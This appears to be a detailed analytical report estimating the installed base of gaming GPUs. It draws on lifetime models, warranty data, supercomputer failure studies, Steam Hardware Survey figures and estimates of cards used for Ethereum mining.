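Engineers often model equipment lifetimes with a Weibull distribution. Under this model, the share of cards still in use at age a is S(a) = exp(−(a/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk of retirement changes with age. That risk is constant if k is 1, rises with age if k is above 1, and is highest at the start if k is below 1.

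The table compares the three shapes, all with a mean lifetime of six years.

| Years since sale | Fixed cut-off | Normal, standard deviation 1.5 | Weibull, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| 8 | 0% | 9% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% | 11% |

With steady sales, all three give the same installed base because they have the same mean lifetime, but they differ in how many old cards remain in use. If makers sell 40 million cards a year, the Weibull curve leaves about 9 million cards in use that are more than ten years old, while the normal curve leaves fewer than 100,000. Some people keep very old PCs running, so the Weibull curve's long tail is probably more realistic, though the k of 2 is only an illustration.

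### How cards go out of use

Some cards break, but many others still work when their owners replace them. The owner may sell the old card, give it to a relative, put it in a second PC, store it in a drawer or throw it away. It stays in the installed base only if someone uses it, although a stored card could return if the newer one breaks or if prices rise.

The interval between upgrades understates a card's lifetime when the old card goes to a second user. Suppose gamers replace their cards every four years, and 60 percent of the old cards go to a second user who keeps them for another three years. The mean lifetime is 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 years. Using the four-year upgrade interval instead would underestimate the installed base by almost a third.

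Stowell, Yumshev and Downes, who studied Britain's electronic waste system, also distinguish a product's lifespan from the time it spends in one household. They list unregistered second-hand sales among the flows that official figures miss.

Laptop owners normally can't upgrade the GPU separately, and a cracked screen or dead battery can put a working GPU out of use. A careful estimate would therefore use a separate survival function for laptops, particularly since they make up over 40 percent of the 800 million.

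### What failure rates can tell

Retailers have the most data on broken cards. TweakTown's *Here's a look at GPU failure rates and warranty claim times* reports defect rates within 24 months from Digitec Galaxus, the largest Swiss online retailer. They ranged from 0.4 percent for Gainward to 2.5 percent for Sapphire. ASUS and MSI, the two biggest brands, both had rates of 1.4 percent.

A failure rate of 1.4 percent over two years is 0.7 percent a year. If cards went out of use only by breaking, and always at that rate, they would last about 140 years on average. Even Sapphire's cards would last 80 years. These figures greatly overstate how long cards stay in use, because breakdowns become more common as parts age and because people retire cards that still work.

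The Swiss rates may be too low. Digitec Galaxus' *Details on the warranty score and return rate* explains that the score uses only the last 24 months of data, so many of the cards have presumably had much less than two years to break. But doubling the rate would still give a mean lifetime of about 70 years. A warranty claim also doesn't always mean a card is retired, since the maker may repair it. The shop's separate return rate is even less useful, because it includes products that customers didn't like, some of which the shop resells.

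Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, had failure rates of 0.25 to 0.45 percent in 2025 for its three most reliable brands of GeForce RTX 50 cards, which were all quite new. The company's 2014 article *Video Card Failure Rates by Generation* separates failures in its own tests from failures after delivery. After delivery, 1.57 percent of GeForce 600 cards failed, compared with 0.64 percent of the newer 700 series, which had had less time to fail. Of AMD's then-latest generation, 13.46 percent failed the company's tests. Such cards count as shipped, even though they never reach a user in working order.

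Warranty spending is even harder to interpret. Notebookcheck reports that warranty claims cost Nvidia 0.9 percent of its GPU sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 and AMD 0.69 percent. These are shares of revenue, so one expensive failure can outweigh many cheap ones. Evanson suggests in *Nvidia spent 1003 percent more on warranty claims in 2025* that the large number of AI accelerators sold that year helps explain the increase, which would make the figures a poor guide to gaming cards.

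Warranty data also stop long before most cards go out of use. An estimate depends on what happens to cards between about their fourth and tenth years, which shops have little reason to track.

### AI Impacts' assumptions and the Titan study

AI Impacts found little data on how long GPUs last when it made its 2023 estimate. It assumed that lifespans were normally distributed with a mean of 6 years and a standard deviation of 1.5, based on anecdotal claims that GPUs last five years with heavy use and seven or more with moderate use. It called its lifespan estimates "highly speculative." For its high case, it assumed that every GPU made since 2010 still existed. For its low case, it used a mean lifespan of 3 years, taken from a study of a supercomputer.

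Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of data, which included each GPU's serial number, position, time in service and whether it failed. They used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that also accounts for units that have not failed when observation ends. They found that reliability depended on how well the cooling system removed heat. The laboratory had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards.

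A later analysis of the same data casts doubt on the three-year figure. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 had a serious memory error and 1,127 lost their connection to the main processor. Both faults were signs of failing resistors and often led staff to replace the GPU. The other 15,099, or 78 percent, had shown neither fault when their observation ended.

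Among the 22 percent of GPUs that failed, failures were most common at around three and a half years. The mean lifetime of all the GPUs was probably a good deal longer, but the data can't show how much longer because nobody knows when the other 78 percent would have failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), another analysis of the Titan data, notes that the same GPU node could fail several times, so a failure didn't always mean the end of a card.

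In estimating the total capacity of Nvidia's datacenter chips, Epoch AI cites the Titan study for a mean of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. That rate is hard to reconcile with the counts above. It implies about 34,000 failures in 100,000 GPU-years, eight times the 4,220 first failures that Min and colleagues counted. Also, only a few of the GPUs that were installed later failed. Repeated failures of the same GPUs may account for part of the gap.

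Epoch AI compared Titan with Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, which had 268 GPU failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, or about one failure per GPU every nine years. It chose a mean lifetime of five years, roughly the geometric mean of Titan's three years and Meta's nine, and used AI Impacts' standard deviation of 1.5. Epoch AI noted that not every failure was fatal, so chips in both systems could have lasted longer than these figures.

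Supercomputers also provide evidence against a three-year physical lifetime. In a blog post, Goedecke points to Titan's successor, Summit, which had more than 27,000 GPUs and ran from 2018 to 2024, and reports finding no evidence that the laboratory had to replace them all. The post also quotes an online comment, which is only anecdotal, about a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years.

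Even a better analysis of the Titan data would apply poorly to home PCs. Titan's GPUs ran almost continuously in tightly packed cabinets, and those in the top cage, where the air was warmer, tended to fail sooner. A gaming card usually runs for a few hours a day and is usually the only GPU in its case. Min and colleagues found that a Weibull distribution fit slightly better than the main alternative, and their result for lost connections corresponds to a k of about 5, which means the failures clustered around one age. The older Titan GPUs shared a defect, failing resistors, that could cause such a cluster, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern in hundreds of different gaming cards.

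More importantly, the Titan study measured breakdowns, while most home users probably retire a card because they want a faster one or are replacing the whole PC.

### Lifetimes in electronic-waste statistics

Official waste statistics are closer to home use because they cover ordinary households and count items discarded for any reason. Forti and colleagues divide electronics into 54 groups of products with similar lifetimes, and provide lifetime profiles for the Netherlands, France, Belgium, Italy and some countries outside the EU. UNITAR's *E-waste Statistics Guidelines (Third Edition)* updates the technical figures, and UNITAR planned to add regional detail on lifespans.

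The lifetimes often come from expert judgment. A Danish study published by Dansk Producentansvar (2021) used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the rest of the panel's, and then fitted a Weibull distribution. The European Commission's *Data and reporting* page has a calculation tool for each country and guidelines for determining lifetimes.

These lifetimes are too long for estimating how many GPUs are in use. Forti and colleagues define electronic waste as equipment that its owner has discarded without intending it to be reused. A card kept in a drawer isn't waste by that definition, so the lifetimes include years of storage. Resale is less of a problem, since a resold card is still in use and doesn't count as waste.

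Waste statistics also usually describe whole computers, but a desktop card can move into its owner's next PC or be removed years before the rest of the old one is discarded. Laptop figures suit laptop GPUs better, though owners may keep an expensive gaming laptop longer than a cheap office one. WEEE Forum's *Towards more meaningful and robust WEEE management targets* (2025) reports that only eight EU countries have adopted the lifetime method, and proposes simplifying it by using one distribution for each broad category of equipment. That might help waste authorities but would make the figures less useful for estimating the lifetime of any one product.

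Lifetimes can also change. Forti and colleagues wrote in 2018 that equipment lifetimes were getting shorter. The high card prices of 2026 may lengthen GPU lifetimes, since owners may wait longer to upgrade and old cards may be worth selling. A survival function that depends only on age would not capture either change.

### The same sales with three lifetimes

None of these sources measures how long gaming cards stay in use. A mean of six years is a reasonable central assumption, though perhaps slightly high given the range that JPR's forecasts imply. Plausible values for the mean run from four to eight years.

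Suppose makers have sold 40 million cards a year for the past 15 years, close to the average for desktop cards since 2016. Suppose also that the average card sold in the latest year performs 20 trillion FLOP/s and that each year's cards are 25 percent faster than the previous year's, so capacity per card doubles about every three years. Lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Cards sold in the past 12 months are six months old on average, so the calculation uses S(0.5) for them, S(1.5) for the previous year's cards, and so on.

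| Age of cards (years) | Capacity per card (trillion FLOP/s) | Millions in use, mean 4 years | Millions in use, mean 6 years | Millions in use, mean 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20.0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1–2 | 16.0 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 2–3 | 12.8 | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| 3–4 | 10.2 | 25 | 38 | 40 |
| 4–5 | 8.2 | 15 | 34 | 40 |
| 5–6 | 6.6 | 6 | 25 | 38 |
| 6–7 | 5.2 | 2 | 15 | 34 |
| 7–8 | 4.2 | 0 | 6 | 25 |
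| 8–9 | 3.4 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 9–10 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Over 10 | 2.1 or less | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cards (millions) | – | 160 | 240 | 320 |
| Total capacity (FLOP/s) | – | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²¹ |

Doubling the assumed mean lifetime from four to eight years doubles the estimated number of cards in use but raises their total capacity by only 45 percent. Compared with the six-year case, a mean of four years lowers the count by a third and the capacity by 22 percent. A mean of eight years raises the count by a third and the capacity by 14 percent.

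Raising the assumed lifespan from six to eight years adds 80 million cards to the estimate. Almost all of them are more than four years old, and their average capacity is 5 trillion FLOP/s, a quarter of a new card's.

The shape of the curve matters less than the mean. With a mean of six years, a fixed cut-off would raise total capacity by about 2 percent, and the Weibull curve with k = 2 would lower it by 6 to 7 percent. The count would stay at about 240 million in both cases.

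The assumed lifetime affects estimated capacity less when hardware improves quickly and sales grow quickly. If new cards in the example were no faster than old ones, doubling the mean lifetime would also double the capacity. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of Nvidia's datacenter chips grew about 2.3-fold a year. When it raised their assumed mean lifetime from three years to nine, its estimate of their total capacity rose only from about 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

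## Using the Steam Hardware Survey

The Steam Hardware Survey makes it possible to estimate the installed base without assuming a GPU lifetime. Valve has surveyed its users' hardware since the early 2000s and in 2008 began updating the results monthly.

### How Valve collects the data

Valve picks Steam users at random for the survey, and anyone can refuse the scan. Valve's *Now Reporting Monthly Trend Data* (2008) explains that the data come directly from computers running Steam, so they don't depend on users remembering which card they own. The scan covers the processor, memory, graphics card, display, drives, operating system and language, and Valve (2010) added a list of installed programs.

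Valve tries to count each computer only once a year, according to a company statement that GamingOnLinux (2018) reprinted. Most of the computers in each month's sample should therefore not have been in the previous month's sample.

Valve publishes the results as percentages, with the change since the previous month. It doesn't disclose how many users it asks, how many refuse, how many computers are in the sample, or whether it weights the answers to match its users as a whole. *Cheese talks to himself (about the Steam Hardware & Software Survey)* raised most of these complaints in 2013, and added that the figures often changed for several days after publication without explanation.

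Cheese roughly estimated the random error by assuming that Valve asked a twelfth of 54 million active users and that half of them agreed to take part. With 2.25 million answers, the maximum margin of error at 95 percent confidence is 0.98/√2,250,000, or about 0.065 percentage points. The real sample does seem to be large. In January 2026, nearly all the GPU models with about 0.2 percent of the sample either held steady or fell by 0.01 or 0.02 points. If the survey covered fewer than 200,000 computers a month, random error would normally scatter the changes more widely, unless Valve averages several months together. Random error is therefore a minor concern compared with who ends up in the sample.

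### The mix of models

Valve (2026) lists about 100 GPU models for September 2026, but that month had an unusual number of Chinese-language users. Subtracting the published change since August from each September figure gives the figures for August, a more ordinary month.

| GPU | August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 3060 | 3.76% | 3.54% |
| GeForce RTX 4060 Laptop | 3.63% | 3.35% |
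| GeForce RTX 5070 | 3.56% | 5.86% |
| GeForce RTX 4060 | 3.42% | 3.72% |
| GeForce RTX 3050 | 3.04% | 2.77% |
| GeForce RTX 5060 | 2.98% | 4.20% |
| GeForce RTX 5060 Ti | 2.41% | 3.87% |
| *All models labeled as laptop GPUs* | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| *All other named discrete GPUs, mostly desktop cards* | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| *All named integrated GPUs* | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| *"Other"* | 9.4% | 8.8% |

By November the RTX 5070 was at 3.68 percent and the RTX 3060 at 3.57 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

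No single model dominates the survey. The seven in the table made up less than a quarter of the August sample, and the rest ranged from the GeForce GTX 970 of 2014 to cards released in 2025. JPR's free shipment figures don't include a breakdown by model, but an estimate of total computing power depends on one because a new high-end card can match dozens of old, cheap ones.

The headline shares for each chip maker are less useful because they combine discrete and integrated GPUs. *Steam Hardware Survey* (Judd, 2026) gives Nvidia 72.3 percent, AMD 19.2 percent and Intel 8 percent for November. Among the named discrete GPUs in Valve's September table, Nvidia has 89 percent and AMD 11 percent. Nvidia's 89 percent is close to its recent share of desktop shipments, but it shipped only about 80 percent of desktop cards in 2022. AMD's share of the cards still in use should therefore be somewhat above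 11 percent, which suggests the survey misses some AMD cards.

The survey's split between desktop and laptop GPUs fits the shipment data poorly. Nvidia gave many older laptop chips the same names as its desktop cards, so a fair comparison has to start with the RTX 30 series, whose laptop versions carry a "Laptop GPU" label. Among the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series in August, the survey showed 0.37 laptop GPUs for every desktop card, about half the average ratio of 0.75 in the shipment figures. Some people may buy these laptops for study or design work and never install Steam. Subtracting desktop cards from JPR's totals may also overstate the number of laptop GPUs.

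### From shares to a number of cards

Turning these shares into a count requires the number of Steam users. Valve last gave an official figure in 2021, when it announced 132 million monthly active users, up from 67 million in 2017, according to DemandSage. DemandSage mistakenly presents the 2021 figure as current, and using it for 2026 makes the count too low.

Newer official figures cover only part of Steam's user base. tbreak's *Steam Estimated at 200 Million Monthly Users, Over 50% Larger Than PlayStation* (2026) reports that Valve disclosed 31.1 million users in the European Union under the Digital Services Act. The analyst Simon Carless combined that figure with bandwidth data to estimate about 198 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025.

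GamesMarket reports that Valve's peak count of people logged in at the same time rose from 25 million to 42 million in five years. If monthly users grew in proportion from 120 million in 2020, there are now about 202 million, close to Carless's estimate.

The calculation for one model is:

cards in use on Steam = share of computers × active users × computers per user

If Steam has 200 million users with one computer each, the RTX 3060's 3.57 percent share in November amounts to 7.1 million cards. Using the official user count from 2021 instead lowers the estimate to 4.7 million.

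The same method gives a total for all discrete GPUs. Named discrete models made up 78.5 percent of the August sample. If "Other" contains discrete and integrated GPUs in the same proportions as the named models, the discrete share rises to 87 percent. With 200 million users, these shares give a total of 157 to 173 million discrete GPUs.

The weakest assumption is that each user has one computer. At a developers' conference in 2026, Valve said that more than half of its active users had played on more than one device in 2025, according to GameDev Reports' *Valve* (2026). If half of users had two PCs and the rest had one, there would be 1.5 computers per user, and the total would rise to between 235 and 260 million discrete GPUs. That is probably too high, because the second device may be a handheld console such as Valve's Steam Deck, a friend's computer or a new PC that replaced the first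 one during the year.

### Which way the errors run

Some errors affect only the total. The count is too high when one PC has several accounts, as when siblings share a computer or a player keeps a spare account. Internet cafes have the same effect on a larger scale. *AMD says Steam Hardware Survey miscounts processor data* (Tyson, 2019) cites a figure of 20 million daily users in 146,000 Chinese cafes in 2015. If ten Steam users share one cafe PC over a month, an estimate based on the number of users counts its graphics card ten times.

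The count is too low because it leaves out people who play without Steam. Microsoft's *Information on Average Monthly Active Recipients of Service in the European Union* lists about 3 million monthly users for its PC games store in late 2025. Even if none of them used Steam, adding them to Steam's 31.1 million would raise the EU total by only about 10 percent. Games with their own launchers, such as *Fortnite* and *League of Legends*, may account for more of the missing players. Both run on modest hardware, so leaving out their players could also make the average PC look faster than it is.

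Refusals distort the mix of models but not the number of users. Owners of expensive PCs may be more willing to share their specifications, which would overstate the share of fast cards, but only Valve has the data to check. Errors in choosing whom to survey can have the opposite effect. Cheese quotes a 2012 notice in which Valve admitted that a bug had excluded brand-new computers until March of that year, so new hardware was underrepresented.

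The survey leaves out models whose share falls below a threshold. Valve doesn't publish the threshold, but the lowest share in the September table is 0.15 percent, or 300,000 cards at 200 million users. A model could have almost that many cards in use and still not be listed. The survey includes those cards in the total under "Other," but any estimate of their computing power would be a guess.

Misidentified cards are a more serious problem, and AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT is the clearest case. AMD began selling it in March 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that it first appeared in Valve's table in the results for May 2026, with a share of 1.35 percent. A card that had slowly grown past the threshold would have entered at about 0.15 percent, so Steam must have been recording it under another name, most likely "AMD Radeon(TM)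 Graphics," a generic label for integrated GPUs. That label's share fell from 2.15 percent in January to 0.81 percent in September (Valve, 2026), a drop of 1.34 points that almost exactly matches the new card's share.

TweakTown's *Valve updates Steam to fix incorrect GPU data* reports that critics suspected Steam was recording the integrated GPU in some PCs instead of the Radeon card. This would make the count of discrete GPUs too low. In late February 2026, Valve changed the test version of Steam to report the GPU with the most video memory (Steam Deck HQ, 2026). Steam still reports only one GPU per computer, so it misses any second card.

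The survey groups some GPU models together, which doesn't affect the total count but makes their computing power harder to estimate. Valve doesn't separate the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the RX 9060 XT, and the GTX 1060 row combines desktop cards with slower laptop chips.

Despite these problems, looking up each GPU model's memory is more reliable than using Valve's separate table of video memory. In November 2026, that table showed the share of computers with 16 GB falling by 9.28 percentage points, while the shares with 8 GB and 12 GB each rose by about 8 points. TechPowerUp noticed that the table of GPU models had barely changed and suspected a reporting bug.

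### Surges of Chinese-language users

The survey's largest swings have come with sudden increases in the share of computers set to Simplified Chinese. In March 2023 that share rose by 25 points to 51.6 percent, and GamingOnLinux (2023) waited for a correction, but Valve didn't make one. In February 2026 the share rose by 31 points to 54.6 percent. The RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87 to 9.42 percent in the same month, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 leaps to top of the Steam Hardware Survey* (2026).

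Such jumps usually disappear. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 is more popular than 5060* (2026) reports that the RTX 5070 was back to 3.29 percent by June. A smaller surge of 7.4 points in September lifted the card's share from 3.56 percent in August to 5.86 percent, and in October it returned to 3.56 percent. Lilly (2026), in *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal*, attributes the reversal to changes in which regions took part.

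Random error can't explain February's jump from 2.87 to 9.42 percent, because it could plausibly produce a change that large only in a sample of about a hundred computers. TechSpot nevertheless describes such swings as usually sampling noise. PC Gamer and UploadVR's *SteamVR Usage Significantly Fell February* (2026) point to the Chinese New Year holiday, when many people in China have time to play. UploadVR reports that the same spike occurs every February. PC Gamer also suggests that new regional prices attracted Chinese players, who had better PCs than average. The holiday doesn't explain the swings in March 2023 or September 2026.

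Valve's September table gives a better idea of which computers joined the sample. The share of computers set to languages other than Chinese fell from 76.0 to 68.6 percent. If the number of those computers stayed the same, newly added Chinese-language machines made up about 10 percent of the September sample. About 27 percent of the added machines would need to have an RTX 5070 to raise that card's share from 3.56 to 5.86 percent. The RTX 5070, RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5060 together would account for 60 percent of the added machines, compared with 9 percent of the August sample. By the same reasoning, about 45 percent of the added machines reported more than 4 terabytes of free drive space.

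These computers are too similar to be household purchases, but an internet cafe may buy dozens of identical ones. Some cafes also run PCs from a shared server, which could explain the enormous drives. Cafe machines probably caused much of the September surge, and perhaps the February one too. By the same calculation, 19 percent of the machines added in February had RTX 5070 cards. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) notes that reported drive space and memory also rose sharply that month.

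Valve has blamed cafes before, saying in its 2018 statement that the way many of them managed their computers had caused it to count their customers repeatedly. It had noticed unusual movements from about August 2017, including changes in GPU shares, and said it had fixed the problem by April 2018. According to Tyson, AMD executive Scott Herkelman disagreed in 2019, saying that Valve had only adjusted its method a little and still counted each login at a cafe as another computer. AMD had an interest in the matter because most cafe PCs used Intel processors, but the surges since then make Herkelman's account more believable.

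Valve can revise published results. UploadVR's *Valve Says It Fixed The Steam Hardware Survey's VR Section* reports that Valve reissued three months of data after complaints about the survey's virtual-reality section.

Months with an ordinary language mix, when Simplified Chinese is at about 24 percent, are safer for estimating the installed base. Even that figure may not be Chinese users' true share, since nobody outside Valve knows how well the survey represents China in an ordinary month.

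It also helps to check which table a news article used. PC Gamer's January figure of 2.87 percent for the RTX 5070 covers only Windows PCs, and the card's share of all surveyed computers was 2.72 percent. The same article gives the RTX 5060's January share as 4.22 percent, which appears to be the size of its increase. Its actual share of Windows PCs was about 2.5 percent.

### What old cards suggest about lifetimes

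The survey can also test the assumed mean lifetime of six years by tracking cards that Nvidia stopped making long ago. In about 2018, when Steam had 90 million monthly users, Digital Trends reported the survey shares of three models from 2016. Multiplying each model's share by the number of users, using 200 million for 2026, gives the number of cards in use in each year. Dividing the 2026 number by the 2018 number gives the fraction still in use.

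| Card | Share, about 2018 | Share, January 2026 | Share, August 2026 | Still in use, January 2026 | Still in use, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1060 | 12.50% | 1.68% | 1.44% | 30% | 26% |
| GTX 1050 Ti | 9.59% | 1.27% | 1.12% | 29% | 26% |
| GTX 1080 | 2.23% | 0.45% | 0.38% | 45% | 38% |

After the adjustment for users, the number of GTX 1060s falls from 11.3 million to 3.4 million by January 2026, a loss of 70 percent. Without the adjustment, the loss would appear to be 87 percent. The GTX 1080, by far the fastest of the three models, has lasted better than the others, so a single survival function for all models probably underestimates how long fast cards stay in use.

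If the average GTX 1060 was sold at the end of 2017, it was about eight years old in January 2026. For 30 percent of cards to remain in use after eight years, the mean lifetime must be 6.5 years under a Weibull curve with k = 2, or 7.2 years under a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If Steam still had only 132 million users, the surviving fraction would be 20 percent and the mean lifetimes would be 5.6 and 6.7 years. All four means are reasonably close to the assumed six years.

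The starting point is uncertain. Shops kept selling these cards after 2018, and some cards that had been mining cryptocurrency later reached gamers second-hand. Both make survival look better than it was. Old cards still running in PCs that no longer have Steam would make it look worse. DLCompare's *GeForce RTX 4060 has emerged as the most popular GPU* (2025) notes that most recent versions of Steam don't work on Windows 7.

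The decline during 2026 is better evidence about the shape of the curve, since it doesn't depend on the 2018 figures. Simplified Chinese had almost the same share in January and August, so the two months are comparable. The GTX 1060's share fell by 14 percent in those seven months, a rate of 23 percent a year. If the number of users grew by 8 percent a year, in line with Valve's figures for peak users, the number of cards fell by about 17 percent a year.

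The fitted normal curve predicts that about 61 percent of eight-year-old cards will be retired within a year, while the Weibull curve predicts about 27 percent. The Weibull curve is therefore more consistent with the survey, though even more old cards may survive than it predicts.

### Other samples of machines

Few other samples are large enough to replace Steam's. One alternative is BOINC, which lets volunteers donate computing time to scientific projects. BOINC records the hardware of participating computers and can detect several GPUs in one machine, so it could show how common second cards are. But powerful cards are probably overrepresented, because volunteers choose to run heavy calculations and some build computers for that purpose. The ratio of volunteers to gamers is also unknown, so BOINC's numbers can't be scaled up to a total.

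Databases of benchmark results, such as those for 3DMark and PassMark, have a similar bias. People often run these benchmarks just after buying or adjusting a card, so new models make up a larger share of the results than of the cards in use.

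## Gaming cards that do other work

During the cryptocurrency boom of 2020 to 2022, people bought millions of gaming cards to mine coins, and some firms buy them for AI servers. Shipment figures include these cards, but the Steam survey misses nearly all of them because people rarely install Steam on a mining machine or a server. An estimate meant to cover only homes therefore has to subtract them if it is based on shipments, but not if it is based on the Steam survey.

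### How many cards mined Ethereum

Most of the miners' cards worked on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Until September 2022, computers on its network competed to guess a number, and the winner received new coins. Dividing the network's hash rate (the number of guesses per second) by that of a typical card gives the number of cards that were mining.

Analysts can't measure the network's hash rate directly, so they infer it from the average number of guesses needed to add a block of transactions, as McDonald (2021) explains in *Ethereum Emissions*. The software adjusted that number to keep blocks about 13 seconds apart, so dividing it by 13 gives the guesses per second. Etherscan's *Ethereum Network Hash Rate Chart* shows a peak of 1,127 trillion guesses per second (TH/s) on May 13, 2022. Other sites' figures differed from Etherscan's by up to 8 percent, which is small compared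 with the uncertainty about the cards.

Peddie's *Nvidia takes steps to protect gaming business* gives a rate of 120 million guesses per second (MH/s) for the RTX 3090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, and 49 MH/s for the older RTX 2080 Ti. Even if every miner had used only RTX 3090s, the peak mining rate would have required 9.4 million of them.

McDonald's data give two different hash rates for a typical card. In benchmarks that miners submitted, the median card drew 109 watts, and machines on one mining pool averaged 0.38 MH/s per watt. Together, these figures imply about 41 MH/s per card and 27 million cards. But many machines on the same pool ran at around 550 MH/s, and McDonald assumed these had six cards each, which implies about 92 MH/s per card and 12 million cards.

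The network's electricity use is more consistent with the slower rate. CCRI's *The Merge* (2022) estimates that the network drew 2,565 megawatts in August 2022. With McDonald's allowances for power supplies, cooling and other parts, a 109-watt card accounts for about 137 watts, so the network had roughly 19 million cards. Its hash rate at the time was about 900 TH/s, or 48 MH/s per card.

Some of the hash rate came from machines built only for mining rather than from gaming cards. The Block's *Bitmain hints at hash rate specification of upcoming Ethereum ASIC miner* (2021) lists one model at 740 MH/s, equivalent to about 15 typical cards, and reports that Bitmain promised roughly 3,040 MH/s from its upcoming E9. According to *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022), the E9 launched in July 2022, so it probably contributed little to the May peak.

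The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimated Ethereum's electricity use, found no study of the market shares of these machines' makers. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) describes the machines as not prominent. Any allowance for them is therefore an assumption, including the 10 percent used below, which would take about 150,000 machines running at 740 MH/s each.

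| Step | Hash rate (TH/s) |
|---|---|
| Network peak, May 2022 | 1,127 |
| Specialized machines, assumed 10 percent | −113 |
| Nvidia's mining-only cards | −28 |
| Miners with a single card, about 3 percent | −34 |
| Gaming cards in dedicated mining machines | 952 |

McDonald estimated the hash rate of the mining-only cards, which had no display outputs, from the $526 million in sales that Nvidia reported. The 3 percent for single cards also comes from McDonald's pool data, in which machines under 100 MH/s were 31 percent of the total but did only 3 percent of the hashing. Many of their owners were presumably gamers who mined when they weren't playing, so those cards belong in a count of gaming PCs.

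At 48 MH/s per card, the remaining 952 TH/s comes to about 20 million gaming cards. The rates of 92 and 41 MH/s give a range of 10 to 23 million.

### Miners' share of purchases in 2021

Miners bought some of those cards before 2021. *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards* (Dow, 2017) reports JPR's estimate that miners bought 4.6 million cards between early 2015 and late 2017. Some of these were probably still running at the peak.

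JPR estimated miners' purchases in the later boom from the attach rate, the number of cards sold per PC. Miners build machines without buying ordinary PCs, so their purchases raise the rate above its usual trend. Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, attributes 25 percent of cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or about 700,000, to miners and speculators. That implies a total of 2.8 million, but makers were shipping around 12 million desktop cards a quarter, so the percentage seems to cover only the midrange and high-end cards in JPR's model. The 700,000 cards were about 6 percent of all desktop cards shipped.

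Bitpro, which resells used mining hardware, made a much higher estimate, that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in about 18 months. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by the average 2021 card price of $1,056 and got 14.2 million cards between October 2020 and March 2022. That was 19 percent of the 73.55 million desktop cards shipped in the period, or about 10 percent of all discrete GPUs, including those in laptops.

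The result depends heavily on the price. At the $1,358 that high-end cards averaged in early 2021, $15 billion would have bought 11 million cards. At the roughly $714 implied by JPR's figures for miners' purchases, it would have bought 21 million.

The network's growth is a check on JPR's and Bitpro's estimates. The hash rate rose by 484 TH/s between May 20, 2021, and the peak a year later. Miners would have needed 5 million more cards at 95 MH/s, the rate The Block gives for an RTX 3080, or 10 million at 48 MH/s. JPR's estimate of 700,000 cards a quarter comes to 2.8 million a year, too few even if all were RTX 3080s. Bitpro's estimate, as converted by Tom's Hardware, comes to 9.5 million a year. Specialized machines supplied some of the growth, but 5 to 10 million cards for 2021 fits the evidence better than JPR's model does.

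In a third estimate, Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* values miners' GPUs at $7.19 billion, or 30 percent of the GPU market. That percentage divides the value of all the GPUs miners owned in 2022 by one year's sales, so it isn't their share of purchases. The market figure of $23.9 billion is also less than half of JPR's $51.8 billion for desktop cards in 2021. Harper's valuation is still compatible with Bitpro's $15 billion, because prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60 percent in the year to August 2022.

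### What happened after September 2022

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, a change known as the Merge. Many miners moved to smaller coins, where the same rewards were then split among far more machines. Kiffer and colleagues converted those coins' hash rates to Ethereum's scale and found that the coins initially absorbed at least 41 percent of Ethereum's former hash rate. More than five months later, they still held at least 12 percent, although mining paid almost 90 percent less than before.

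Neumueller reports in *Blockchain sustainability beyond Bitcoin* that nearly 80 percent of the combined hash rate of Ethereum and four rival coins had disappeared by March 2023, after the Merge ended mining on Ethereum. The remaining fifth includes machines that were already mining the other coins before the Merge. Without those, about 13 percent of Ethereum's hash rate remained. This is close to the estimate by Harper and Vera (2022), who calculated in *How Much ETH Hashrate Can Ethereum Classic and Other Coins Absorb?*, just before the Merge, that other coins could profitably take on about 16 percent.

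It is less clear where the rest of the cards went. Neumueller describes a second-hand market so full that it affected GPU makers, and Harper reports that many miners had sold their cards early. Other miners switched their machines off. The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* quotes an estimate that as many as 20 to 30 percent did so soon after the change, though they could still sell the cards later. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, turned their GPUs to AI and scientific computing. None of these sources measures how many cards miners resold, stored or scrapped.

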